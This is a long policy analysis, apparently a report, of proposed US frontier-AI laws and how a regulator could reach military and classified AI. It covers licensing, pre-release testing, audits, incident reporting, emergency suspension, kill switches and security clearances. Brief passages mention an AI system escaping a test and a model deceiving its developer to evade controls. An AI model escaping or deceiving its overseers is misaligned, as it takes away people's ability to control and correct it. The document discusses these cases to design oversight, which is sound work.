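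Registration under the text differs from licensing in that the Under Secretary has no grounds for refusing a complete filing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before political opinion in Washington turned against it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the fullest recent licensing proposal, though it is a framework and not yet a bill. A new National AI Charter Authority would license AI companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

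A vote in Congress on each large company would invite lobbying unrelated to safety. Revoking a charter would also be a difficult penalty to use, because it could close a company whose models hospitals and banks rely on. A regulator with no milder sanction might therefore tolerate many violations before revoking one.

### Testing before release

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not require a model to pass a government test before release. The developer would publish a report on the model, including the results of its own risk assessments, by the day it releases the model. It could redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, but would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. The June draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it, FedScoop reported. That is ten times its present appropriation, but CAISI's standards would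 have stayed voluntary.

Two other bills would make government testing compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take another 30, to look for capabilities useful in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. But they could release it if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

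Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would put AI testing under the Energy Department, a civilian department that also builds the country's nuclear warheads. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

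A deadline makes the tester's budget very important. Under the Gottheimer bill, an administration that wanted models released quickly could understaff the reviewers and let the 60 days run out. Without the deadline, the same shortage would hold up every developer. Testers also need enough time to try attacks that the developer didn't think of.

Testing at release also comes too late for some dangers, as OpenAI's escaped system showed in July. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation under which oversight would start earlier. Companies would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that critics think this would still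 not stop the most dangerous advances. The rules would also be hard to enforce because internal use, unlike a release, is not public.

### Audit

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of audit, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains. A yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation (a private auditor licensed by the government) would also judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices were good enough.

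The verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously. The company would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. If the verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within a week. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of each regular report.

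This design is decent but has several weaknesses. The developer would choose its verifier, which gives verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the same complaint about current practice, in which safety claims rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the main deterrent to a careless audit would be losing their licence. Trahan's plan to have the government assign evaluators would remove the developer's choice, but it would also let an official assign a lenient evaluator to a favoured company.

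The timetable contains a less obvious loophole. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client. An Under Secretary who never licensed a verifier could therefore postpone the strictest part of the law indefinitely.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks it is a mistake to start with private auditors because no real market for independent AI auditing exists yet. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have the government do the checking first and hand work to approved private firms as they develop. The government would always keep the power to step in when those firms failed. This approach costs more public money and needs the testers that CAISSI has struggled to hire, but it avoids the gap that would open if Congress required audits before anyone could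 do them.

### Incident reports and inspection

A regulator learns from incident reports what its tests missed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had happened, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that adds to catastrophic risk. California's law generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*.

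How a bill defines the incidents it covers matters more than the deadlines it sets. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might have missed the event that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act excludes tests only from its clause on deception. Its clause on loss of control would probably have covered the breach, although the bill never defines "loss of control".

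A developer knows about an incident first and has reasons not to call it one, so a regulator needs the developer's employees to speak up. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could presumably use the bill's confidential channel for the public to report incidents, but the Under Secretary would not have to read those reports, and the bill does not protect employees from retaliation.

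Inspection powers would let the regulator examine a company without waiting for a report. The July text gives the Under Secretary no general right to enter a company's premises or question its staff. Officials could read the verifier's full reports and supporting material and order an extra assessment at any time, but they would mostly see what the verifier saw. Amodei's outline would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". Evaluators who work in a laboratory every day would notice things that a visiting auditor wouldn't, but they may also come to share the company's view of what is normal.

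Those evaluators would need technical skill as well as access. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said of AI models that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

### Corrective orders and emergency suspension

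Suppose a verifier finds that a company's safeguards are inadequate but that no disaster is imminent. Under the July text, the company must answer the verifier, and the Under Secretary must receive the verifier's opinion of the answer. The bill sets no specific penalty for a company that replies on time but changes nothing, although the Under Secretary could specify by rule when corrective action becomes compulsory. Trahan's corrective orders would fill this gap by letting the regulator require a particular fix, such as better security for a model's weights, without shutting anything down. To write a good order, the regulator would have to understand the company's systems well enough to know which fix would work.

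For urgent dangers, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
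2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. Before it ends, the Secretary may issue a final order, with a written finding, for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

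The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The developer can then appeal the court's decision. Until there is a final order, courts may hear only constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days before any judge considered the evidence, and the official who issued the order, or someone that official chose, would conduct the hearing before then.

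Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal court in Washington to do so, according to Baker Botts. That would protect developers much better from a mistaken or vindictive Commerce Secretary, but the government would have to prove its case while the system was still running.

The word "imminent" also limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms, and an imminent one as "present or impending". A Secretary could therefore argue that any model that poses such a risk today qualifies, even if the harm were years away.

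The power could also go unused. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then do nothing. Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about a referral that led to no order. State attorneys general who had signed up for reports might hear of it. Sending each referral to the congressional committees as well would be an easy improvement.

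A suspension order would cover modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its outputs, but it couldn't retrieve weights that other people have already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act would address a related problem by requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

One clause of the FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June would have been open to challenge under such a rule. But an administration could probably avoid the rule by giving another reason for the restriction, such as espionage.

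### Penalties

Most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry a penalty of up to $1 million each for every day they lasted. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring ten years in prison. The corresponding maximum daily penalties under the AI Kill Switch Act are $2 million and $20 million.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for a single violation that lasted a year would be at most $365 million. That is more than a fifth of the yearly revenue of a company that only just qualified as very large, but less than 1% for a company earning $50 billion a year. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would stay proportionate as companies grew.

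The Under Secretary could neither impose these fines nor sue for them. The Attorney General would bring the cases, so the regulator would depend on the Justice Department, as most federal agencies do. State attorneys general could also sue over most violations, though not over emergency orders. They would be the only enforcers in the bill whom the President could not dismiss. But a federal suit over the same violations would pause a state's suit, and a weak federal settlement might end it.

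The July version would pair this role with a ban on new state transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties for developers. The proposal in Trahan's November summary would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Surviving state laws would remain in force if a future administration stopped enforcing the federal one.

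### Approval before release or audit afterwards

Supporters of approval can point out that no regulator can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Even a model that stays on the company's own computers can do harm quickly, and a verifier who reports every six months could miss several releases. Anthropic put out two models within three weeks in September. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the most information and gains the most from the release. Under audit, the government has to find the problem and justify acting on it, and by then millions of people may be using the model.

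Supporters of audit doubt that anyone knows how to run an approval process for models. If evaluation methods are as immature as the Institute for Security and Technology thinks, officials would often have little basis for approving or refusing a model, and an approval might reassure people who should stay careful. Audits also cover a company's security, staffing and internal use of models, which testing a finished model would not reveal.

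Their best argument, though, is that an official who has to approve every release can hold one up without giving much of a reason, and the President can now dismiss that official. This already happens to some extent without a statute. Executive Order 14409 expressly rejects preclearance and gives the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Yet ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A licensing law would make that leverage permanent unless it also set out the criteria. Under an audit system, an official who wants to stop a model has to issue an order with written reasons, and the company can contest it.

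Approval makes most sense where a mistake would be permanent and the test is fairly well developed. Publishing the weights of a model that is very good at cyberattacks meets both conditions. For routine updates to models that a company can still withdraw, audit with a power to suspend seems enough. A statute could combine the two by listing a few capabilities that require approval, setting a firm deadline for decisions, and requiring written reasons for every refusal. It is harder to settle what should happen if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic release would limit political delay, but it would also let a government avoid review by underfunding the testers. For models that nobody could recall, Congress would do better to let a court extend the deadline.

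### What each power costs in independence

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect officials from dismissal if they hold executive power, and nearly every power in the FRONTIER Act is executive. Most of these powers have a weaker, non-binding version. An Authority limited to those versions would have a better chance of keeping its officials protected from dismissal.

| Power | Version that binds companies | Version that does not |
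|---|---|---|
| Standards | Minimum requirements with penalties | Voluntary guidelines |
| Registration or licensing | Ban on operating without it | Public list that companies may join |
| Testing | Release depends on the result | Tests of models that developers submit |
| Audit | Compulsory audits by licensed verifiers | Published reviews of audits that companies commission |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory reports with deadlines | Confidential voluntary reports |
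| Inspection | Demands for access, as part of enforcement | Visits by consent |
| Orders and suspension | Any order to repair or stop | Public warnings and advice to Congress |
| Penalties | Fines and lawsuits | Referral to prosecutors |

Compulsory testing that served only to inform Congress would fall somewhere between the columns.

An Authority with only the weaker versions of these powers would closely resemble CAISSI with a statute and a protected head, able to embarrass a developer but not to stop one. Congress could instead have one body investigate what models can do and another act on the findings. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill, proposes such an investigator, a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that would establish the causes of major incidents and suggest remedies. The board could not regulate, and its findings could not make anyone liable (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans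 Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The bill would place it inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so it would lack the independence that its lack of power might have allowed.

Private verifiers have some independence because the President cannot dismiss them, but under the FRONTIER Act they need a licence from the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary must revoke it on finding, for instance, that new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. Because the field changes so fast, an official who wanted to remove an awkward verifier could often make that case. Congress could make this harder by requiring a hearing before an independent panel and by letting the verifier finish and publish any assessment it had already begun.

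## Whether the regulator could reach military and classified AI

The powers in the pending AI bills apply mainly to companies. But a model that a company sells to the public may also run on the Pentagon's computers, and the military can retrain it or commission its own. The Authority could probably test a frontier model before the developer delivered it to anyone. Its powers after the military took delivery would depend on the defence exemption Congress wrote, whether the Authority's staff could get security clearances, and how far Congress may regulate what the commander in chief does with the armed forces.

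### How laws treat defence uses

A national-security exemption wholly or partly removes military, intelligence or classified uses of AI from a regulator's reach. The simplest kind is complete exclusion, as in the European Union's AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that anyone, whether a ministry or a private company, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Nobody has to apply for the exclusion or report it. A system loses the exclusion if it is also used for other purposes. For example, the Act's preamble explains that a system built for the army comes back under the rules if the police start using it.

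American environmental statutes start from the opposite position. Military bases must obey the federal hazardous-waste law unless the President decides that exempting one is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most a year, though the President can renew it, and every January the President must send Congress a list of exemptions and the reasons for them. The best-known case is the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51. Workers sued over the burning of toxic waste there, and in 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from disclosing classified information under the law, but not from the rules on handling the waste. Presidents can also use such powers much more broadly. In 2025 President Trump used a national-security clause in the Clean Air Act to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations from tighter mercury limits.

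Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, is a regulator inside the defence organisation. Its director serves for eight years, far longer than most senior officers stay in a post, and works for both the Navy and the Energy Department. The same office designs the reactors and sets the safety rules for running them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license them. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident, which counts against the view that a buyer can't judge its own tools. But a reactor failure would first hurt the Navy's own crews and could close foreign ports to its ships, so the Navy has reasons to be strict with reactors that it would lack with an AI model used for hacking.

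In 1988, after years of safety and pollution problems at the plants that make nuclear weapons, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside adviser. The board can inspect the Energy Department's weapons sites, subpoena witnesses and recommend changes, but it cannot order them. The Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. If the Secretary rejects one and the board repeats it, the Secretary must report the final decision to Congress. When the danger is imminent, the recommendation goes to the President.

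The board has had trouble getting information. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that let officials withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made and narrowed the range of facilities the board could examine. Congress strengthened the board's right of access the following year, and in 2022 the board and the department signed an agreement on how to apply it. In 2025 departures left the board without the three members it needs for a quorum, so its advisory role did not protect it from the problems that more powerful commissions face.

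Congress can also divide a field by user, as it has done with radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses private users, while the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, assigns frequencies to federal users. One group's transmissions can still interfere with the other's. In 2020 the FCC let the company Ligado use frequencies near those of GPS, although the Pentagon and the NTIA objected. The NTIA asked the FCC to reconsider, and Congress ordered an outside study.

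| Approach | Who decides | Who is told | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exclusion (EU AI Act) | Nobody has to | Nobody | Argue that the use is not exclusively military |
| Presidential exemption (hazardous-waste law) | The President, a year at a time | Congress, every January | Ask Congress to change the law, or sue over duties that remain |
| Regulator inside defence (Naval Reactors) | The programme's director | The Navy and the Energy Department | Go to the two departments' leaders |
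| Outside adviser (nuclear safety board) | The Energy Secretary | The public and Congress | Repeat the advice and force a final answer |
| Division by user (radio) | The FCC or the NTIA | Each agency consults the other | Negotiate, go to Congress, or challenge the FCC in court |

### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon now checks its own AI, but it has no official whose job is as secure or as specialised as that of the director of Naval Reactors. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI systems lawful and requires those systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence write the standard testing methods and send them to two White House officials for review. Some of the rules are secret, because the memorandum provides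 for a classified annex.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz contrast this with President Biden's policy, which relied on voluntary testing at NIST. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the new approach can combine speed with safeguards, but wants Congress to write its main elements into law and fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and agrees that commanders should answer for the AI they use, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, dismissing the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

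The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This is reasonable, since a supplier could otherwise switch off an army's equipment during a battle. The requirement also reflects a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

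Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress or any civilian safety body.

#### Autonomous weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, the main rule on autonomous weapons, three senior Pentagon officials normally have to approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military uses it (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Two officials take part in both reviews. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Under a law passed for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about each waiver within 30 days and give an unclassified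 reason.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates on its own, without a person approving every shot. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but that would be a stricter rule than the one the Pentagon has.

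The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. A regulator that relied on public rules would not have known about the change until a reporter obtained a copy.

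NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warned that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The definition would also matter to an outside regulator, because it would set the scope of any exemption for such weapons. A Senate bill published on GovInfo would count a weapon as autonomous if it could choose and attack targets without further input, even if a human supervisor could override it.

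#### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week. He projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing has partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, but the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

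Having fewer testers matters more because some AI projects don't closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that only three of the ten posts in the division that teaches those principles were filled in February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these problems are. The principles are also only guidance, so a project can depart from them without breaking a rule.

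The Pentagon can write demanding rules for AI-assisted software. Its software instruction of September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions. Suppliers of AI coding tools must let designated officials audit how the tools are used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Authority could reasonably ask companies for similar access, since those that sell to the Pentagon already have to provide it.

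Last year's defence law also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Basumallik and colleagues note that the method is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year and is no longer in research or testing. This definition may exclude the most capable models, since access to them could be limited to a few dozen people.

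A separate steering committee is supposed to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon was due to set it up by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it had. Safety work may struggle for attention, judging by Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

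### Four hard cases

#### The same model for the public and the military

Suppose a company sells one set of model weights to ordinary businesses and to the Pentagon. The civilian sale would keep the model under the EU's AI Act, and most American bills would give the developer the same duties as for any other frontier model. The Authority could test the weights without seeing classified information. Dividing responsibility by user would work badly here, because a weakness in the shared weights would affect both sets of customers.

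The Authority would run into trouble if it suspended a model the Pentagon uses after finding a serious danger in it. If the Pentagon uses the model through the company's servers, the suspension could also cut off the Pentagon, which NSPM-11 tells agencies to prevent. If the Pentagon has its own copy, an order to the company won't stop the Pentagon from using it.

Congress could let military use continue under a temporary exemption that the President has to grant and explain. The exemption makes sense when the danger comes from malicious users, since a model too good at hacking for public release might be useful to Cyber Command. It makes less sense when the danger is that the model escapes human control, because that could happen on a military network too.

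#### A civilian model retrained on classified data

Once the military had retrained a model, the Authority would learn much less about it from tests on the original version. Further training can weaken a safeguard, as the British institute found with its filtered protein models. Training on classified documents can also leave fragments of them in the weights, so the government would have a genuine reason to classify the new model.

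An exclusion like the EU's would prevent the regulator from examining the retrained version if only the military used it. A regulator inside the Pentagon could get access more easily, but it would report to the people who wanted to use the model. An outside body modelled on the nuclear safety board seems better. Its cleared experts could examine the retrained model, send a classified recommendation to the Defense Secretary, and require an answer that Congress could read. Congress would also have to require the Pentagon to tell that body whenever it retrained a frontier model, or nobody outside the Pentagon would know that a new test was needed.

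#### A model built to military order

NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products aren't suitable. The FRONTIER Act is poorly suited to AI developed this way. Its stricter tiers depend on a developer's revenue and spending, and a government laboratory has no sales revenue. A private contractor might fall into those tiers because of its other business, but the Act's public reports would be hard to write for a classified weapon.

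Naval Reactors has some advantages as a model here, because its engineers are involved from the design stage, while an outside tester may arrive after the important choices have been made. But a military hacking model could spread to civilian computers whose owners would have had no say in its design. Congress created the nuclear safety board for a similar reason, since weapons plants endangered people who lived nearby. An internal regulator could handle the engineering while an outside board checked the risk to the public.

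#### An unreleased model in an intelligence agency

The public may not know that an intelligence agency is using a particular model. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says the NSA reportedly kept access to Anthropic's Mythos under a limited waiver after NSPM-11 took effect. Even an intelligence agency within the Pentagon could have a model with too few users to count as a major system under last year's defence law.

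A statute that required testing before public release would not cover this model. Congress could instead require a test before the developer gave the weights, or access to them, to anyone outside the company, including the government. The Authority would then learn the model's capabilities, but not how the agency planned to use it. Other bodies would have to oversee the agency's operations. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could do part of this if it had a quorum, and the congressional intelligence committees could do the rest.

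No single exemption handles all four cases well. Complete exclusion is the easiest to write, but the regulator would lose track of a model once the military started changing it. A workable law would probably cover every frontier model until its first delivery, let the President exempt military uses for limited periods, and have outside experts with security clearances examine models that the military had retrained or built.

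### Who could see classified systems

Those outside experts would need security clearances, so the President, who controls clearances, could stop their work before it began. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints.

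The Supreme Court ruled that the board could check whether the Navy had followed proper procedure, but could not decide whether Egan deserved a clearance. It said the President's authority to control national-security information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress. It also said that courts had been reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Supporters of a strong presidency stress the constitutional passage, while supporters of Congress reply that the Court was interpreting an employment statute and left room for Congress to write a clearer one.

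Refusing security clearances can halt an investigation without anyone dismissing the investigators or abolishing their office. This happened in 2006, when the Justice Department's ethics office wanted to examine the role of government lawyers in the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. President George W. Bush refused its investigators the clearances they needed, and the office closed the inquiry. It reopened the inquiry the following year, after the investigators received the clearances.

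The Authority could face the same treatment even if its statute let it inspect any frontier model. Congress could require agencies to decide on clearances for the Authority's employees within a fixed period, give written reasons for refusals, and report every refusal to the intelligence committees. It could also fund enough cleared staff that losing one or two would not end an investigation. A President might still claim a constitutional right to refuse every clearance, and the courts have not settled how far a specific statute could override that claim.

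Clearance also doesn't guarantee access. Agencies normally require a "need to know" as well, and some programmes keep their own lists of who may enter. The Authority's right of access should therefore specify what it needs, such as test results, retraining records and a working copy of the model. A general duty to cooperate would leave too much to the discretion of the agency under inspection, as the nuclear safety board discovered in 2018.

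### Congress and the commander in chief

Even with full access, the Authority might not be able to give orders to the military. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, but it also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". It has no provision for cases where one of those rules interferes with a command.

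The case for the President is that someone has to be in charge of a war. A commissioner who could stop a missile-defence system during an attack would be making a military decision from outside the chain of command. Justice Department lawyers applied similar reasoning in 1996 to a bill that would have restricted the President's power to put American troops under United Nations commanders. They concluded that Congress could not dictate whom the President chose to exercise operational control. On this view, a law that gave the Authority a veto over AI in combat would be at least as objectionable.

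Congress has restricted the military for two centuries. During an undeclared naval war with France, it authorised the Navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports. The President's instructions also covered ships sailing from them. When a captain seized a ship sailing from a French port, the Supreme Court in 1804 held him liable for the damage, even though he had followed orders. Justice Robert Jackson gave the most widely used account of such conflicts between the President and Congress in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. He wrote that a President has the least power when acting against the will of Congress, and wins only if the Constitution gives the power to take that action to the President alone.

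Congress also regulates weapons before the armed forces can use them widely. The law generally bars a major weapons programme from entering full production until operational testing is complete. In a 2008 historical study, David Barron and Martin Lederman argued that there was little early support for a general presidential right to ignore laws about the conduct of war. They thought there was better support for the view that Congress could not transfer command from the President to someone else.

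If they are right, it matters a great deal when the Authority can use its power. A law requiring independent tests before the Pentagon buys or connects a frontier model looks like a rule for the armed forces, while one letting a commissioner shut down a targeting system during a battle looks more like command. Some AI systems will fall between these, since a model may receive an update while troops are using it. Congress could require a new test after major changes, with a temporary emergency exception, and would have a fairly strong legal basis for doing so.

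Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, if the Authority could bind companies, the President could probably dismiss its heads, so it could hardly take command away from the President for long. The constitutional objection would then apply mainly to duties in the statute itself, such as a ban on using an untested model. The ruling also makes the Authority a weaker check, because a President who disliked its decision about a military system might be able to dismiss its heads instead of going to court.

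### What Congress is considering

Congress is already writing rules for military AI, mainly through the yearly defence authorisation bill rather than a law for an AI regulator. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not voted on its committee's version, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says both bills will expire if Congress does not pass a final one by 3 January. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that negotiators could release a compromise bill within days.

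The Senate committee's text would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and end their operation. The weapons would also have to record how they chose targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses, and nobody could use AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These rules are useful, but the Pentagon's operational test office would check whether the systems work as expected. The administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

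Another provision in the Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth is already preparing a similar command. The testers would know the weapons well, but they would work for the commander who wanted to use them.

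The House committee's version would go further on one point, extending limits on autonomous weapons to AI that helps plan missions or select targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Such AI can shape a decision to attack without firing anything itself. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as attempts by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The bills would do this mainly by imposing duties on the Pentagon and requiring reports to Congress, and would not give a civilian regulator authority over military AI.

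The general AI bills come closer to creating such a regulator but cover the government's own use of AI less. According to the law firm Akin, the duties in the June draft of the Great American AI Act apply primarily to large developers. The FRONTIER Act likewise regulates companies. A developer selling to the Pentagon would still have to assess its model and report serious incidents, but those duties would not by themselves let the Under Secretary inspect how a military unit had changed the model. The American AI Security Act would bring the NSA into testing before release, giving a defence agency more power over civilian models without giving civilians matching power over the NSA's own.

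The AI Kill Switch Act could directly conflict with the Pentagon's policy, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to deny companies the shutdown ability that the Act would require them to keep. A developer that rented one model to both civilian and military customers might be unable to comply with both the Act and the policy. Congress could avoid this by requiring every military copy to have a shutdown control held by government operators, and by letting the Authority test the control before delivery. Someone in the chain of command, rather than the company, would then be able to disable the military's copy.

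## Why regulators and commands come into conflict

Replacing the leaders of the departments involved would not end the clash between the AI Kill Switch Act and NSPM-11 over shutdown controls, because several causes of such conflicts don't depend on who holds the posts. The regulator and the command have different missions and are blamed for different mistakes. Their legal powers overlap, one side controls the secret information, and their budgets and political allies are unequal. Both depend on the same few developers. Emergencies favour whichever body acts faster, and the President commands one side while also settling disputes between the two.

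### Different missions, different blame

Officers in a command answer for operations that fail or start late, while officials at a safety regulator answer for accidents they could have prevented. The two groups can therefore agree on what a test result means and still make opposite decisions.

Suppose the failure of a military AI model would do society 1,000 units of harm. Waiting for more safety work would do 15 units of harm but remove the risk. The command bears all the harm from waiting but only half the harm from a failure, because the other half falls on civilians. The public blames the regulator for all the harm from a failure but only a third of the harm from waiting, since few people notice a benefit that arrives late. The expected harm from proceeding is the chance of failure multiplied by the harm a failure would do.

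| Chance of failure | Whose costs | Proceeding | Waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Society | 20 | 15 | Wait |
| 2% | Command | 10 | 15 | Proceed |
| 2% | Regulator | 20 | 5 | Wait |
| 1% | Society | 10 | 15 | Proceed |
| 1% | Command | 5 | 15 | Proceed |
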